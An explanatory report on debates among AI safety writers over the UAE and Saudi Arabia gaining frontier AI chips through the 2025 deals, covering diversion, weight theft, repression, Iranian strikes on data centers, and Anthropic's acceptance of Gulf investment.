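# AI Safety and Effective Altruist Views on Authoritarian States Gaining Frontier Compute

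## What it means for a state to gain frontier compute

Frontier compute means the large clusters of advanced AI chips that companies need to train the most capable AI models or to run them at scale. American firms own most of it, and most of it is in the United States. In May 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let much more of it go to two Gulf monarchies, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. People worried about the dangers of advanced AI had been arguing about such a step since 2024, and the deals made the argument much more intense.

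Much of this debate takes place on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of AI, on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism (a movement that seeks to do the most good), and on the newsletter platform Substack. Zvi Mowshowitz writes a Substack newsletter on AI and reposts it on LessWrong. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, also ran his long piece on the Gulf deals as *About That AI Middle East Deal*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had raised the subject a year earlier in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, publishes essays on his website, and a memo he wrote to staff about Gulf investors leaked in July 2025. Researchers at Washington think tanks supply many of the facts. Views differ among these people, and some of them could accept data centers in the Gulf on the right terms.

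The word "authoritarian" in this debate describes how a country governs itself. Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026), part of a yearly survey, rates the country "Not Free" and gives it 18 points out of 100, with 5 of 40 for political rights and 13 of 60 for civil liberties. The state bans political parties and holds limited elections for an advisory body, while seven hereditary rulers hold ultimate executive, legislative and judicial authority. The country scores 0 out of 4 for free media and 0 out of 4 for an independent judiciary. These scores don't measure whether the UAE is a dependable partner abroad. The US government counts it as a Major Defense Partner, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives that status as a reason for loosening export controls.

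### Why the argument is about chips

An AI developer needs skilled people, data, algorithms, electricity and chips. Chips are the easiest of these for a government to withhold, because very few companies can make the best ones and chips can't be copied like files.

Mowshowitz assumes that the supply of top American chips is roughly fixed and that American technology companies have the money to buy all of it, so every chip sent to Abu Dhabi is one that somebody else does not get. He grants that if the real shortage is money or electricity, what the Gulf has to offer matters a lot more.

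Chips can also be counted. A data center that draws as much power as a city is hard to hide, and research groups such as Epoch AI estimate the computing power of individual sites. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) advised observers who might never see the text of a Gulf deal to judge it by its chip numbers, beneficiaries, security measures and concessions.

Training a model and running the finished one, which is called inference, both require chips of this kind. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on suitable hardware, but the number of chips they have limits how many copies they can run at once and how fast. A government that steals weights therefore gains little if it has no chips, while one that has chips can run models that developers give away, or train its own, without stealing anything. This is roughly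 why Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, expect AI infrastructure to shape the global balance of power.

### One site, four positions

"The UAE is getting frontier compute" can mean that the UAE hosts a data center, uses the chips, owns them, or holds shares in the company whose models run on them. People in the debate often switch between these meanings, even though the arrangements give a state quite different powers.

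A 1-gigawatt data center in a Gulf monarchy would use about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) puts the number of chips this could power at roughly 500,000, while the ratio in Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), 35,000 chips per 100 megawatts, implies 350,000. This report uses 400,000 as a rough figure.

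A state may only host frontier compute, as when an American cloud company owns every chip on the site and an American AI developer rents them all. The state provides land, power and police. It can cut the electricity, close the gate, hold up engineers' visas or change the law, and it can bargain by threatening to do so. At the extreme, it can expropriate the site. In a dispute, the foreign owner would have to plead before judges who answer to the same rulers. But as a host, the state cannot run anything on the chips, because it has no account on the machines. If it seized them, it would have no assured supply of spare parts or newer chips.

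A government can also **use** chips it doesn't own. If it rents a tenth of the site, some 40,000 chips, it can use AI in every ministry and have AI read its citizens' messages. How closely the supplier can oversee this depends largely on what the government rents. If it buys access to a company's model, the company keeps the weights and can watch for abuse and refuse requests. If it rents bare chips, it can load its own model, and the cloud company will know much less about what the machines are doing. The supplier can end the contract in either case. The government doesn't need a data center at home, since it could rent the same capacity in Texas through remote access, the use of chips in another country over a network.

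**Owning.** If a state company buys the 400,000 chips, it decides who gets time on them. It can train a national model, keep a service running after a foreign partner withdraws, or rent capacity to third parties. Renting raises the worry about diversion, in which chips, or computing time on them, reach a party that was not meant to have them. But owning the chips does not give the company the weights of the leading closed models or the engineers to build a rival. The chips also age quickly, so the company has to keep buying from a supplier that answers to the US government.

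The owner of AI chips doesn't have to host or use them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* lists an American site where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. A Gulf state that paid for chips in New Mexico would have an owner's rights under American law, but it could not physically block access to them.

**Investing.** Suppose the state owns nothing on the site, but its investment fund holds 5% of the AI developer that rents it. The fund shares in the profits and, depending on the terms, may also get votes, inside information or a board seat. It cannot assign chips to jobs and has no right to the model weights. Any influence it has comes from the developer's hope that it will invest again. How much influence that hope gives the fund is a separate dispute, centered on Amodei's memo.

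The UAE holds or seeks all four positions, mainly through two companies. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, builds and owns data centers. MGX, a state-backed Abu Dhabi investment company, has bought shares in leading AI developers. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, oversees both, so the legal separation between owner and investor may not mean much. Saudi Arabia's equivalent is Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund and chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman.

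### The May 2025 deals

The deals followed the end of the diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025, in its last weeks. The rule sorted countries into tiers, limited AI chip exports according to tier, and put new controls on some model weights. The UAE was among the countries whose access it restricted. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* recounts that the Trump administration announced on May 12, 2025, days before the implementation deadline, that it would drop the rule. Commerce officials stopped enforcing it at once but removed most of it from the regulations only on November 19, 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Older rules still required a license for every sale of the chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

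Three days after that announcement, the U.S. and UAE presidents unveiled a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 10-square-mile site that G42 would build and several American companies would help operate. The department reserved the compute for American "hyperscalers" (very large cloud companies) and for approved cloud providers.

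The first phase is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. G42's partners are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), put the cluster's cost at $30 billion. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate data centers in the United States.

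The best-known number in the debate is the 80/20 split in the UAE chip deal. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025) gives the reported terms as up to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips a year, with 400,000 going to American firms operating in the UAE and 100,000 to systems that G42 operates. The UAE would host all of the chips, including the 80% that defenders of the deal can point to as owned and operated by American firms. G42's 20% is also large. Chavez describes a cluster of about 100,000 such chips as a rival to the largest in the world at the time, and G42 could receive that many every year.

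He also gives 100,000 chips for the whole 1-gigawatt first phase, which is hard to reconcile with the other estimates. That number fits the first 200 megawatts much better, because the Middle East Institute's ratio gives exactly 100,000 chips for 200 megawatts.

Saudi Arabia's agreements differ from the Emirati ones, and from each other, as a comparison drawn from Chavez shows.

| Deal | Who owns the facility | Who runs the computing | Announced size |
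|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42 (UAE, 2024) | G42 | Microsoft runs its Azure cloud inside G42's buildings | $1.5 billion from Microsoft for a minority stake in G42 |
| Stargate UAE (2025) | G42 | OpenAI, Oracle and other US firms, by expectation | 1 gigawatt |
| Amazon and Humain (Saudi Arabia, 2025) | Undisclosed | Amazon runs the cloud; Humain builds models on it | Over $5 billion |
| Nvidia and Humain (Saudi Arabia, 2025) | Humain, by expectation | Humain | 500 megawatts, starting with 18,000 chips |

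The Nvidia and Humain deal comes closest to full state control, because a company that the crown prince chairs would host, own and operate the whole project. The Microsoft deal is the furthest from state control. Microsoft invested in the Gulf company G42 and received a seat on its board. The two companies also agreed to settle disputes by arbitration in London rather than in the Emirati courts. Chavez found no comparable agreement for Stargate UAE.

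The chips arrived slowly for more than a year. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each, enough to fill about 100 megawatts of data center capacity in each country. Just Security reported that only a "first batch" of unknown size had reached G42 by July 2026.

That month the department moved the UAE into a group of favored countries, mostly NATO members and other allies, and let the Emirati government and approved companies import AI chips without a license. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, names G42 and its affiliate Core42 among the approved companies, along with OpenAI, Microsoft, Oracle and several other American firms. The exemption covers a list of companies, not the whole country, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). MGX still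 needs licenses, which the department plans to "favorably review". Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment.

Just Security's contributors read the new rule as letting G42 buy millions of chips without the security conditions on its earlier shipments. The Commerce Department called the new access consistent with the May 2025 framework. If the contributors are right, export licenses no longer hold G42 to a fifth of the total, and the 80/20 split depends on the two governments choosing to keep to it. Washington took back some control in November 2026, when it began to require a license for chips going into data centers anywhere in the world that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. This requirement limits how G42 can use the chips but doesn't change its right to own them.

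### What is running in late 2026

Far less data center capacity is running than the announcements suggest. The UAE has 475.8 megawatts in operation across 26 sites, according to an industry report covered in Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* (2026). The six Gulf monarchies together have 1,055.5 megawatts. These figures include data centers that store bank records and serve web pages, so the AI share is smaller by an unknown amount. The planned campus would have more than ten times the UAE's current capacity.

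Khazna, a G42 subsidiary, operates 286 of those megawatts, or 60% of the national total. G42 therefore already dominates its home market, whatever happens with the campus.

As of mid-November, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE had not yet started running but were expected to before the end of the year. After Iranian attacks on data centers in the region, Emirati officials began to consider spreading the rest of the campus over many sites, though G42 told Reuters that work was going to plan. Humain is going ahead with plans for more than 6 gigawatts and says it is on schedule, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). All the data centers now under construction in Saudi Arabia, including Humain's, total 485.9 megawatts, less than a twelfth of what Humain alone plans.

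## Arguments about data centers on Gulf soil

Mowshowitz wrote his analysis in May 2025, while the security terms of the deals were still secret. He judged the deals by the Trump administration's own standard, whether they would help the United States stay ahead of China in AI. He found the public case for them weak but didn't rule out a good deal. In the ChinaTalk version, he says the United States could let data centers operate in the Gulf, pay their Gulf investors and even serve local users without really handing over the compute, but only if Americans controlled and monitored the machines at least as closely as they do at home.

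Mowshowitz would accept the deals only if four conditions held: the security arrangements were robust and left Washington with the leverage; no better deal was available; friendship with the two monarchies was worth more than it looked from outside; and the deals made a large difference to how many advanced chips the United States or China could put to work, for instance because American companies would otherwise have lacked the money or electricity. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, faced many of the same unknowns but leaned the other way, supposing that as president he would do the deals, though he had "very little confidence in anyone's judgments here".

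Mowshowitz also disagreed with David Sacks, the White House AI czar who helped lead the negotiations, about what winning means. As Mowshowitz reads him, Sacks measures success by sales of American chips, so a G42 cluster full of Nvidia hardware more or less counts as American. Mowshowitz cares about who can use the chips, because he expects the chips to determine who gets superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

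### Diversion to China

People who worry about diversion assume that China badly wants more advanced chips and that the controls on Gulf sites would not stop it from getting some. There is good evidence that China wants them. Mowshowitz points out that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, said a lack of compute had held it back.

The argument is mostly about whether the controls can be enforced. Sacks said that an auditor could simply visit a data center and count the server racks, which stand 8 feet tall and weigh two tons. Mowshowitz was appalled, because counting racks doesn't show whether the right chips are still inside and can't detect remote access, which he thinks is a much more likely route than smuggling. Jordan Schneider, who edits ChinaTalk, doubted that there would be enough auditors. In 2022 a former senior export control official had told him that the Commerce Department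 had two people in China to do site inspections.

Mowshowitz then asked o3, at the time one of OpenAI's leading models, how many chips would leak from a G42 data center if counting racks were the whole security regime. The model's 90% confidence interval ran from 5% to 50%. G42 was to get 20% of the chips, and Mowshowitz assumed, generously, that nobody would smuggle any out of the American companies' 80%. The share of all compute in the UAE that would leak is then:

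- at the low end, 20% × 5% = 1%
- at the high end, 20% × 50% = 10%

On the reported 500,000 chips a year, that would be 5,000 to 50,000 chips.

These numbers are very weak evidence. They come from one model's answer to one question, and no record of past forecasts supports the "90%". The question also assumed a security regime so weak that Mowshowitz presumed the government would not adopt it. According to a related answer from o3, export rules already treated remote access by restricted users as a violation, but the United States began to require licenses for data centers that serve Chinese companies on a large scale only in November 2026. The multiplication still shows why the 80/20 split matters. If the American share is secure, smuggling can take at most 20% of the total. That limit no longer applies if the July 2026 rule lets G42 buy as many chips as it likes.

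Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) gave the best reply to the diversion argument in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, published by SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. They call the worry overplayed because American cloud companies, or firms close to them, would run or use most of the compute. They want physical inspections, since someone with access to a chip can fake its reported location, and strict identity checks on anyone who rents a large amount of computing time. They admit that such checks can fail, as when the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made most of the silicon for Huawei's Ascend AI chips on orders from what they call a shell company. Schneider "generously" gave the US government a 15% chance of holding firm on security once industry and politicians pushed back.

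A Chinese company could use a front company to rent chips in Texas as well as in Abu Dhabi. Remote access is therefore a reason to check customers everywhere. It counts against Gulf sites in particular only where Washington has less reason to trust the company doing the checking, which applies much more to G42's share than to Microsoft's.

### Theft of model weights

A developer can spend billions of dollars training a model whose weights fit into a few terabytes. To serve its best model from Abu Dhabi, the developer has to keep a copy of those weights there. The host government would be unusually well placed to steal that copy, because it polices the site and has power over many of the people who work there.

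Patel and colleagues thought developers could manage this risk by combining network security, restrictions built into the hardware, guarded premises and background checks on staff, so that one failure would not expose the weights. They also wanted the UAE to pay American-led teams to look for weaknesses. Mowshowitz agreed that such work would help but wasn't sure anyone would do it, and he thought failure "would be catastrophic".

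Helen Toner, then running the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, told Wiblin in September 2025 that the United States was not on track to stop China from stealing its most advanced models. If she is right, the models are already insecure at home, and a Gulf site would add one more way to steal them. But unlike most thieves, the Gulf host would have a very large number of suitable chips in the same building. Developers could avoid much of the added danger by keeping their newest models at home and serving older ones from the Gulf, though the site would then be worth less to them.

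### Repression and the word "democratic"

Toner herself objected mainly to the kind of government that would gain from the deals. She cited mass trials of Emirati dissidents, the persecution of their families, and an economy that relies on migrant workers with few rights, some of them in what amounts to forced labor. She said the ruling family's priority is to stay in power, so a deal that gives it access to world-class supercomputers is "pretty concerning".

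OpenAI had described Stargate UAE as "rooted in democratic values" and as an alternative to authoritarian versions of AI. When Wiblin asked on the 80,000 Hours podcast whether this was boundless cynicism, Toner answered, "It certainly looks cynical to me." She had sat on OpenAI's board and voted to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, so she was not a neutral observer, but the criticism doesn't depend on her neutrality. One could call the project democratic in the sense that its American suppliers come from a democracy, but its customers could include an authoritarian government. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, has said that the finished cluster could connect every UAE government agency to the most advanced models, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times.

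Toner didn't rule out Americans building data centers in the Gulf. She saw a natural trade, in which the United States supplies chips and the Gulf supplies land and energy. She had also heard people compare such data centers to American military bases, and she granted that a site fully under US control might not have many downsides. She thought the danger grows as the host gets ownership, usage rights or physical access.

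Defenders of the deals can reply that the UAE doesn't need a giant cluster to watch its people. MEA Tech Watch's *OpenAI’s “Stargate UAE” Sparks Debate Over AI, Democracy, and Authoritarianism* quotes Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations, who expects the Chinese AI systems already used in Emirati surveillance to stay for years. Toner herself made a similar point about China, saying that human rights abuses often rely on image and speech recognition, which don't require enormous numbers of chips.

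That reply works for today's surveillance, but Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes something worse. Autocrats now depend on people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. A government with powerful AI would need fewer people, and it could have the AI read everyone's messages and list those who disagree with the government. Doing that for a whole population would take a lot of inference. But hosting a data center doesn't by itself let a government use the chips, so the argument from repression is strongest against G42's own chips and against contracts that leave an American supplier unable to refuse a request.

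### Cutting the power and seizing the site

Mowshowitz worried that the Gulf states would use their control of the electricity as leverage. He compared the United States to a bank that has made a loan so large that the bank is in trouble if the borrower doesn't pay. Schneider wanted American cloud companies to have an off-switch for the machines, which would keep a government from running them without permission but wouldn't stop it from cutting the power.

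A Gulf government that cut power to a data center would also hurt itself. It would lose its tenants, the next shipment of chips, and perhaps American support for its security. Just Security reports speculation that the Gulf states committed to American AI to keep that support after the oil age, which would give them good reason to leave the power on. The strength of their threat depends on how much American AI comes to rely on the site. A developer with a twentieth of its compute in Abu Dhabi could withstand a shutdown, but one with half its compute there could not. One Trump administration official told the New York Times that the most powerful AI training facility of 2029 might be in the UAE, which would be much closer to the second case.

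Amodei warns that governments with large data centers on their territory could in principle seize them and use the AI inside for their own ends. He worries about this less than about China, because most of these countries have no company that builds frontier models. Seizing data centers would let them run frontier AI on a large scale but not advance the frontier. In a footnote, he accepts that data centers in such countries might help democracies compete with China, particularly if companies from democracies control them, and he sees little risk unless the sites are very large. On balance, he advises caution about putting very large data centers where the rule of law is weak.

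The seizure he describes would be difficult. The government would need a usable model, people who could run the system, and chips that the owner had not disabled from abroad. Even then, without new American chips, its cluster would slowly fall behind.

Amodei's reassurance about the frontier also depends on how AI research develops. In the same essay, he writes that AI may be only one or two years from building its own successor without human help. If that happens, a government that has seized both the chips and a frontier model could use the model for research, and its lack of engineers would matter less. It would still have far fewer chips than the American developers, but the distinction between running frontier models and advancing the frontier would offer less protection than it did when Amodei wrote.

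### Where the chips would otherwise have gone

All of these risks could be worth taking if the deals gave American companies a lot more compute, and Patel and colleagues think they do. They argue that AI projects had become too large for even the richest technology companies to finance alone, and that many smaller cloud companies have weak credit. Gulf funds have cheap capital and are more willing to speculate with it. The Gulf also has plenty of energy at a time when data centers are running into the limits of the American grid.

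Whether this is right depends on what would have happened to the same chips without a deal. Suppose the UAE gets 500,000 chips a year, 400,000 of them for American companies and 100,000 for G42. If American companies could have installed all 500,000 at home, the deal loses them the 100,000 that go to G42 and puts the other 400,000 within reach of a foreign government. But if a power shortage at home would have left half of the chips idle, American companies would have run only 250,000 without the deal, compared with 400,000 with it. The deal gives them more working chips whenever they could have used fewer than 80% of the 500,000 at home. The true break-even point is lower, because a chip in Abu Dhabi is not as good for them as one in Texas.

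Mowshowitz called the question of money "a major crux" and was not convinced that companies able to borrow so cheaply needed Gulf investors. He also distrusted the UAE's promise to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Its existing direct investment there was $38 billion, and its wealth funds held $1.9 trillion in total.

He took the argument about electricity more seriously and called power the "clearly valuable thing" in the deals. But he regarded the American shortage as a policy choice, since the country has the natural gas and could overrule the permitting rules that slow construction. The scale of the campus supports him, since its 5 gigawatts would be about 1% of what American power plants produce on average. The full campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon,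 2026). So the Gulf's advantage is less its spare electricity than a government that can get things built quickly. But the first 200 megawatts are still not running a year and a half after the announcement.

Cheap Gulf power could also draw away projects companies would otherwise build in the United States. LCRS Politica's *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* warns of a race to the bottom, in which every AI developer feels it must use Gulf energy and capital because its competitors do. The deals would then weaken the pressure to fix the American grid, the remedy Mowshowitz most wanted.

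### Whether China would supply the Gulf instead

The usual answer to all these objections is that the Gulf would otherwise turn to China. In *Why the US should build data centers in Dubai and Riyadh*, Mohammed Soliman (2025) of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the UAE and Saudi Arabia have shown a clear preference for American technology and could become the base from which American AI reaches Asia and Africa. He expects China to fill the gap quickly if Washington turns them away out of suspicion or because they are not democracies. In a January 2026 brief for the institute, he added that settled rules for chip exports would encourage other emerging markets to choose American suppliers too.

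The claim that the Gulf would otherwise turn to China was wrong about chips in 2025. Even Patel and colleagues, who favored the deals, wrote that Huawei lacked the capacity to sell its Ascend chips outside China. Schneider estimated that the United States was offering ten times what Huawei could supply any time soon, and concluded that the Gulf's real alternative was no chips at all. Toner called the companies' version of the claim "totally disconnected from the reality". A Gulf buyer would also have risked violating US export controls, because new Commerce Department guidance treated the use of Ascend chips anywhere in the world as a violation.

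China's ability to export AI chips had changed only a little by late 2026. Patrick (2026) reported in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* that in June Huawei was still only considering whether to offer the chips there. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) says that Huawei was exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, but that its chips still trailed Nvidia's best and its next model would not go on sale until 2027. These reports cover Huawei's plans rather than its factory output, but a company with hundreds of thousands of good chips to spare would probably already be selling them abroad. China could not have matched the American offer in 2025 and very probably could not in 2026. It may be able to later, which is why Patel and colleagues wanted to win the Gulf's custom before Huawei had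 anything to sell.

It is less clear how long that business would last. The UAE has shown some loyalty in return for American chips, removing Huawei equipment from its networks to secure Microsoft's investment in G42. Mowshowitz doubts that the chips tie anyone to other American products, because a programmer can often switch from one AI model to another by changing a few lines of code. Saudi Arabia's conduct supports his view. The Washington Institute lists Humain's agreements with Tencent Cloud and Lenovo, as well as an Arabic-language model built on a Chinese one. In *Saudi AI Ambitions Create US Opening*, the same think tank notes that most of Humain's partners are still American, and it reads the kingdom's strategy as an effort to diversify and gain leverage.

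Soliman's argument is therefore stronger on goodwill and software than on chips. A flat refusal could push Gulf governments toward Chinese models and cloud services, which they can already get, but it would not have given them a Chinese version of Stargate UAE. So Washington could hold out for better terms, as both Schneider and LCRS Politica recommended. Schneider suggested charging three times the market price and spending some of the money on enforcement.

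### The Iran war

In 2025 the two sides argued mostly about what the host governments might do, but the first serious damage to Gulf data centers came from Iran. After the war with the United States and Israel began in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf neighbors that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. The site is near an air base that houses American troops and has come under attack.

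The UAE did nothing to provoke missile strikes except ally itself with the United States, so a more trustworthy host would have been no safer. American control of the chips would answer many of the other objections, but it doesn't prevent strikes and may make the site a more tempting target. Like military bases, the data centers can become targets that the United States has to defend, which is probably not what people who made the comparison intended. One reader had commented under Mowshowitz's piece in ChinaTalk that Washington was creating "another Taiwan we have to protect". People who mainly fear an autocracy armed with AI would still find a strike less bad than a seizure, because destroyed chips give nobody new powers. The difference matters less to those who want American companies to have as much compute as possible, since the chips are lost either way.

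The attacks also hurt the Gulf's reputation as a safe place for foreign companies, which Foreign Policy says its governments had spent years and billions of dollars building. The UAE is redesigning its campus, and Reuters' sources expect the first gigawatt to stay at the original site with added protection and the rest to be dispersed. Officials are considering building some of the data centers underground and putting those that hold the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. The plans include missile and drone interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling.

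A dispersed campus would be harder to destroy but also harder to inspect. American auditors would have to visit many sites instead of one, and some would be underground. Some would also hold Emirati military data, and the government would have the most reason to keep foreigners out of those.

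## Arguments about taking Gulf money: the Amodei memo and its critics

Gulf states also buy shares in AI developers, and Anthropic at first avoided this money. In 2024 it turned down Saudi investors, and Amodei cited national security, according to Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI*. It had less say over shares that others were selling. The crypto exchange FTX had bought a large stake in Anthropic before it collapsed, and in March 2024 its bankruptcy estate agreed to sell about two-thirds of that stake for $884 million. The largest buyer, at about $500 million, was a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. Anthropic itself went looking for Emirati money more than a year later.

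In July 2025 Amodei told his staff in a Slack message that Anthropic would now seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. WIRED obtained the message and published much of it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* compared the message with his earlier public position that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world.

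### What Amodei argued

His case comes down to four claims:

1. Anthropic needs a great deal of capital to stay at the frontier of AI.
2. The Gulf has a great deal of capital, "easily $100B or more".
3. Selling a purely financial stake is different from handing over the AI supply chain, meaning the chips and the data centers.
4. A company can want a rule that forbids everyone to do something, and still do it once the rule has failed and its rivals are going ahead.

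The fourth claim concerned Anthropic's competitive disadvantage. Anthropic had unsuccessfully opposed large training clusters in the Gulf, and Amodei wrote that other developers now seemed to think it was fine to run their largest training jobs there, which put Anthropic at a disadvantage. He wanted to offset some of this disadvantage in a less objectionable way. The investment was to be "narrowly scoped" and purely financial, according to Kurko's *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (2025).

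Amodei acknowledged that the money would enrich dictators, which he called "a real downside", but he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He also expected the prospect of future rounds to give the investors some soft power. He worried that they would offer the very largest sums only with further demands attached, so he proposed to see how much Anthropic could get without agreeing to any, probably many billions, and then "hold firm if they ask". He saw a danger that standards would erode, with companies getting more and more entangled in the region because each step brought an advantage over competitors.

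Amodei was less patient with the charge of hypocrisy. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) reports that he put it under "Comms Headache" and blamed "very stupid" commentators.

### Whether Anthropic needed the money

The Gulf has the capital. Qatar's sovereign fund manages more than $580 billion, according to Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reports that MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund, is working toward $100 billion. But a fund's size doesn't show how much it will invest in one company.

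Gulf funds joined three investment rounds after the memo. Qatar's fund joined a $13 billion round in September 2025, and Anthropic named it as a "significant" investor. Qatar's fund and MGX both took part in a $30 billion round in February 2026 and a $65 billion round that May. MGX co-led the February round with four other investors, according to EnterpriseAM. Days before that round closed, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) put MGX's planned contribution in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Even $900 million would have been only 3% of the final $30 billion. The terms were not yet settled, so MGX's actual contribution may have been higher. But the round was expected to raise somewhat more than $20 billion and ended at $30 billion, so Anthropic could very probably have found the money elsewhere.

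Anthropic's later financial accounts further weaken the argument from need. The company filed the prospectus for its stock market listing in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. It had also taken in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of the year. With hindsight, it could have refused all Gulf money without running short of cash.

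Still, a large bank balance can be useful without being spent, because landlords presumably want to know that a tenant can pay before they sign large leases. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. The other ways of raising money have drawbacks too. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom is financing Anthropic's chip rent through $42 billion of notes at 9% compound interest.

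Amodei also couldn't have known in July 2025 how much Anthropic's valuation would rise. Investors valued the company at $183 billion that September and at $965 billion the following May. His claim about capital was reasonable when he made it, but Anthropic accepted MGX's investment in 2026 even though the claim was much weaker by then.

All of this assumes that Anthropic should be at the frontier, which some of its critics on LessWrong and the EA Forum deny. They think advancing AI capabilities is itself the main danger, so they see a well-funded Anthropic as harmful whether the money comes from Abu Dhabi or California.

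### What a small shareholder can get

A Gulf fund would have too few votes to control Anthropic. At the September 2025 valuation, a billion dollars would have bought slightly over 0.5% of the company, and all the investors in the $65 billion round together got less than 7%. Their votes also count for little. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic has five classes of common stock and put only one of them on sale. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through their own special class of stock.

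Soft power is harder to measure. A critique of Anthropic posted to LessWrong and the EA Forum in November 2025 describes how it could work. A company that will have to raise money again learns to keep its investors happy, and their wishes may then affect where it builds data centers, how hard it lobbies for export controls and which governments it sells to. Amodei's plan to hold firm when an investor asks for something doesn't cover cases in which the company has already dropped an idea the investor would have objected to.

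The critique's evidence is about Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing. In 2024 California was considering a safety bill, SB 1047, that would have required cloud companies to check the identity of large customers. According to the critique, Anthropic lobbied hard against this provision, although it hardly affected Anthropic and mattered a lot to Amazon. If that is right, an investor has already shaped Anthropic's lobbying on a safety bill, and Amodei was too confident. But Amazon could do Anthropic far more harm than MGX could, since Anthropic's models run on Amazon's machines. Google also has more leverage than any Gulf fund is known to have, because it can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, as Rijo found in the exhibits to the prospectus.

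The size of a stake matters less than what else the shareholder controls. MGX by itself supplies nothing that Anthropic can't get from another investor. That would change if Anthropic rented a large data center from G42, because MGX and G42 have the same chairman, who could then shut off the data center's power. OpenAI is closer to this position than Anthropic, since MGX owns part of OpenAI and G42 is building Stargate UAE for it. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that MGX also has a stake in xAI. The fund therefore stands to profit from several of the leading developers and has less reason to pressure any one of them.

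Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 reduced the soft power that worried Amodei. That power came from the hope of another private funding round, and Anthropic can now sell shares to the public instead. Gulf investors can still build a relationship with the company in other ways. The Intercept found internet records showing that G42 and MGX have both set up their systems so that staff can use Anthropic's tools, though the records don't show how much either company uses them or pays. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*, notes that the listing came while an Emirati delegation was seeking closer ties with American firms.

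### Whether Amodei would hold firm

The founders' control protects Anthropic from its shareholders, but it also means few people could stop the founders from accepting a Gulf government's terms. The obvious check on them is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and chooses some of its directors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an older EA Forum post, argued that the trust could hold the company to account only if the board and stockholders had much less power over it than they might have, and urged Anthropic to publish the agreement that sets out the trust's powers. The prospectus partly settled how much power the trust has. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule it. He thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

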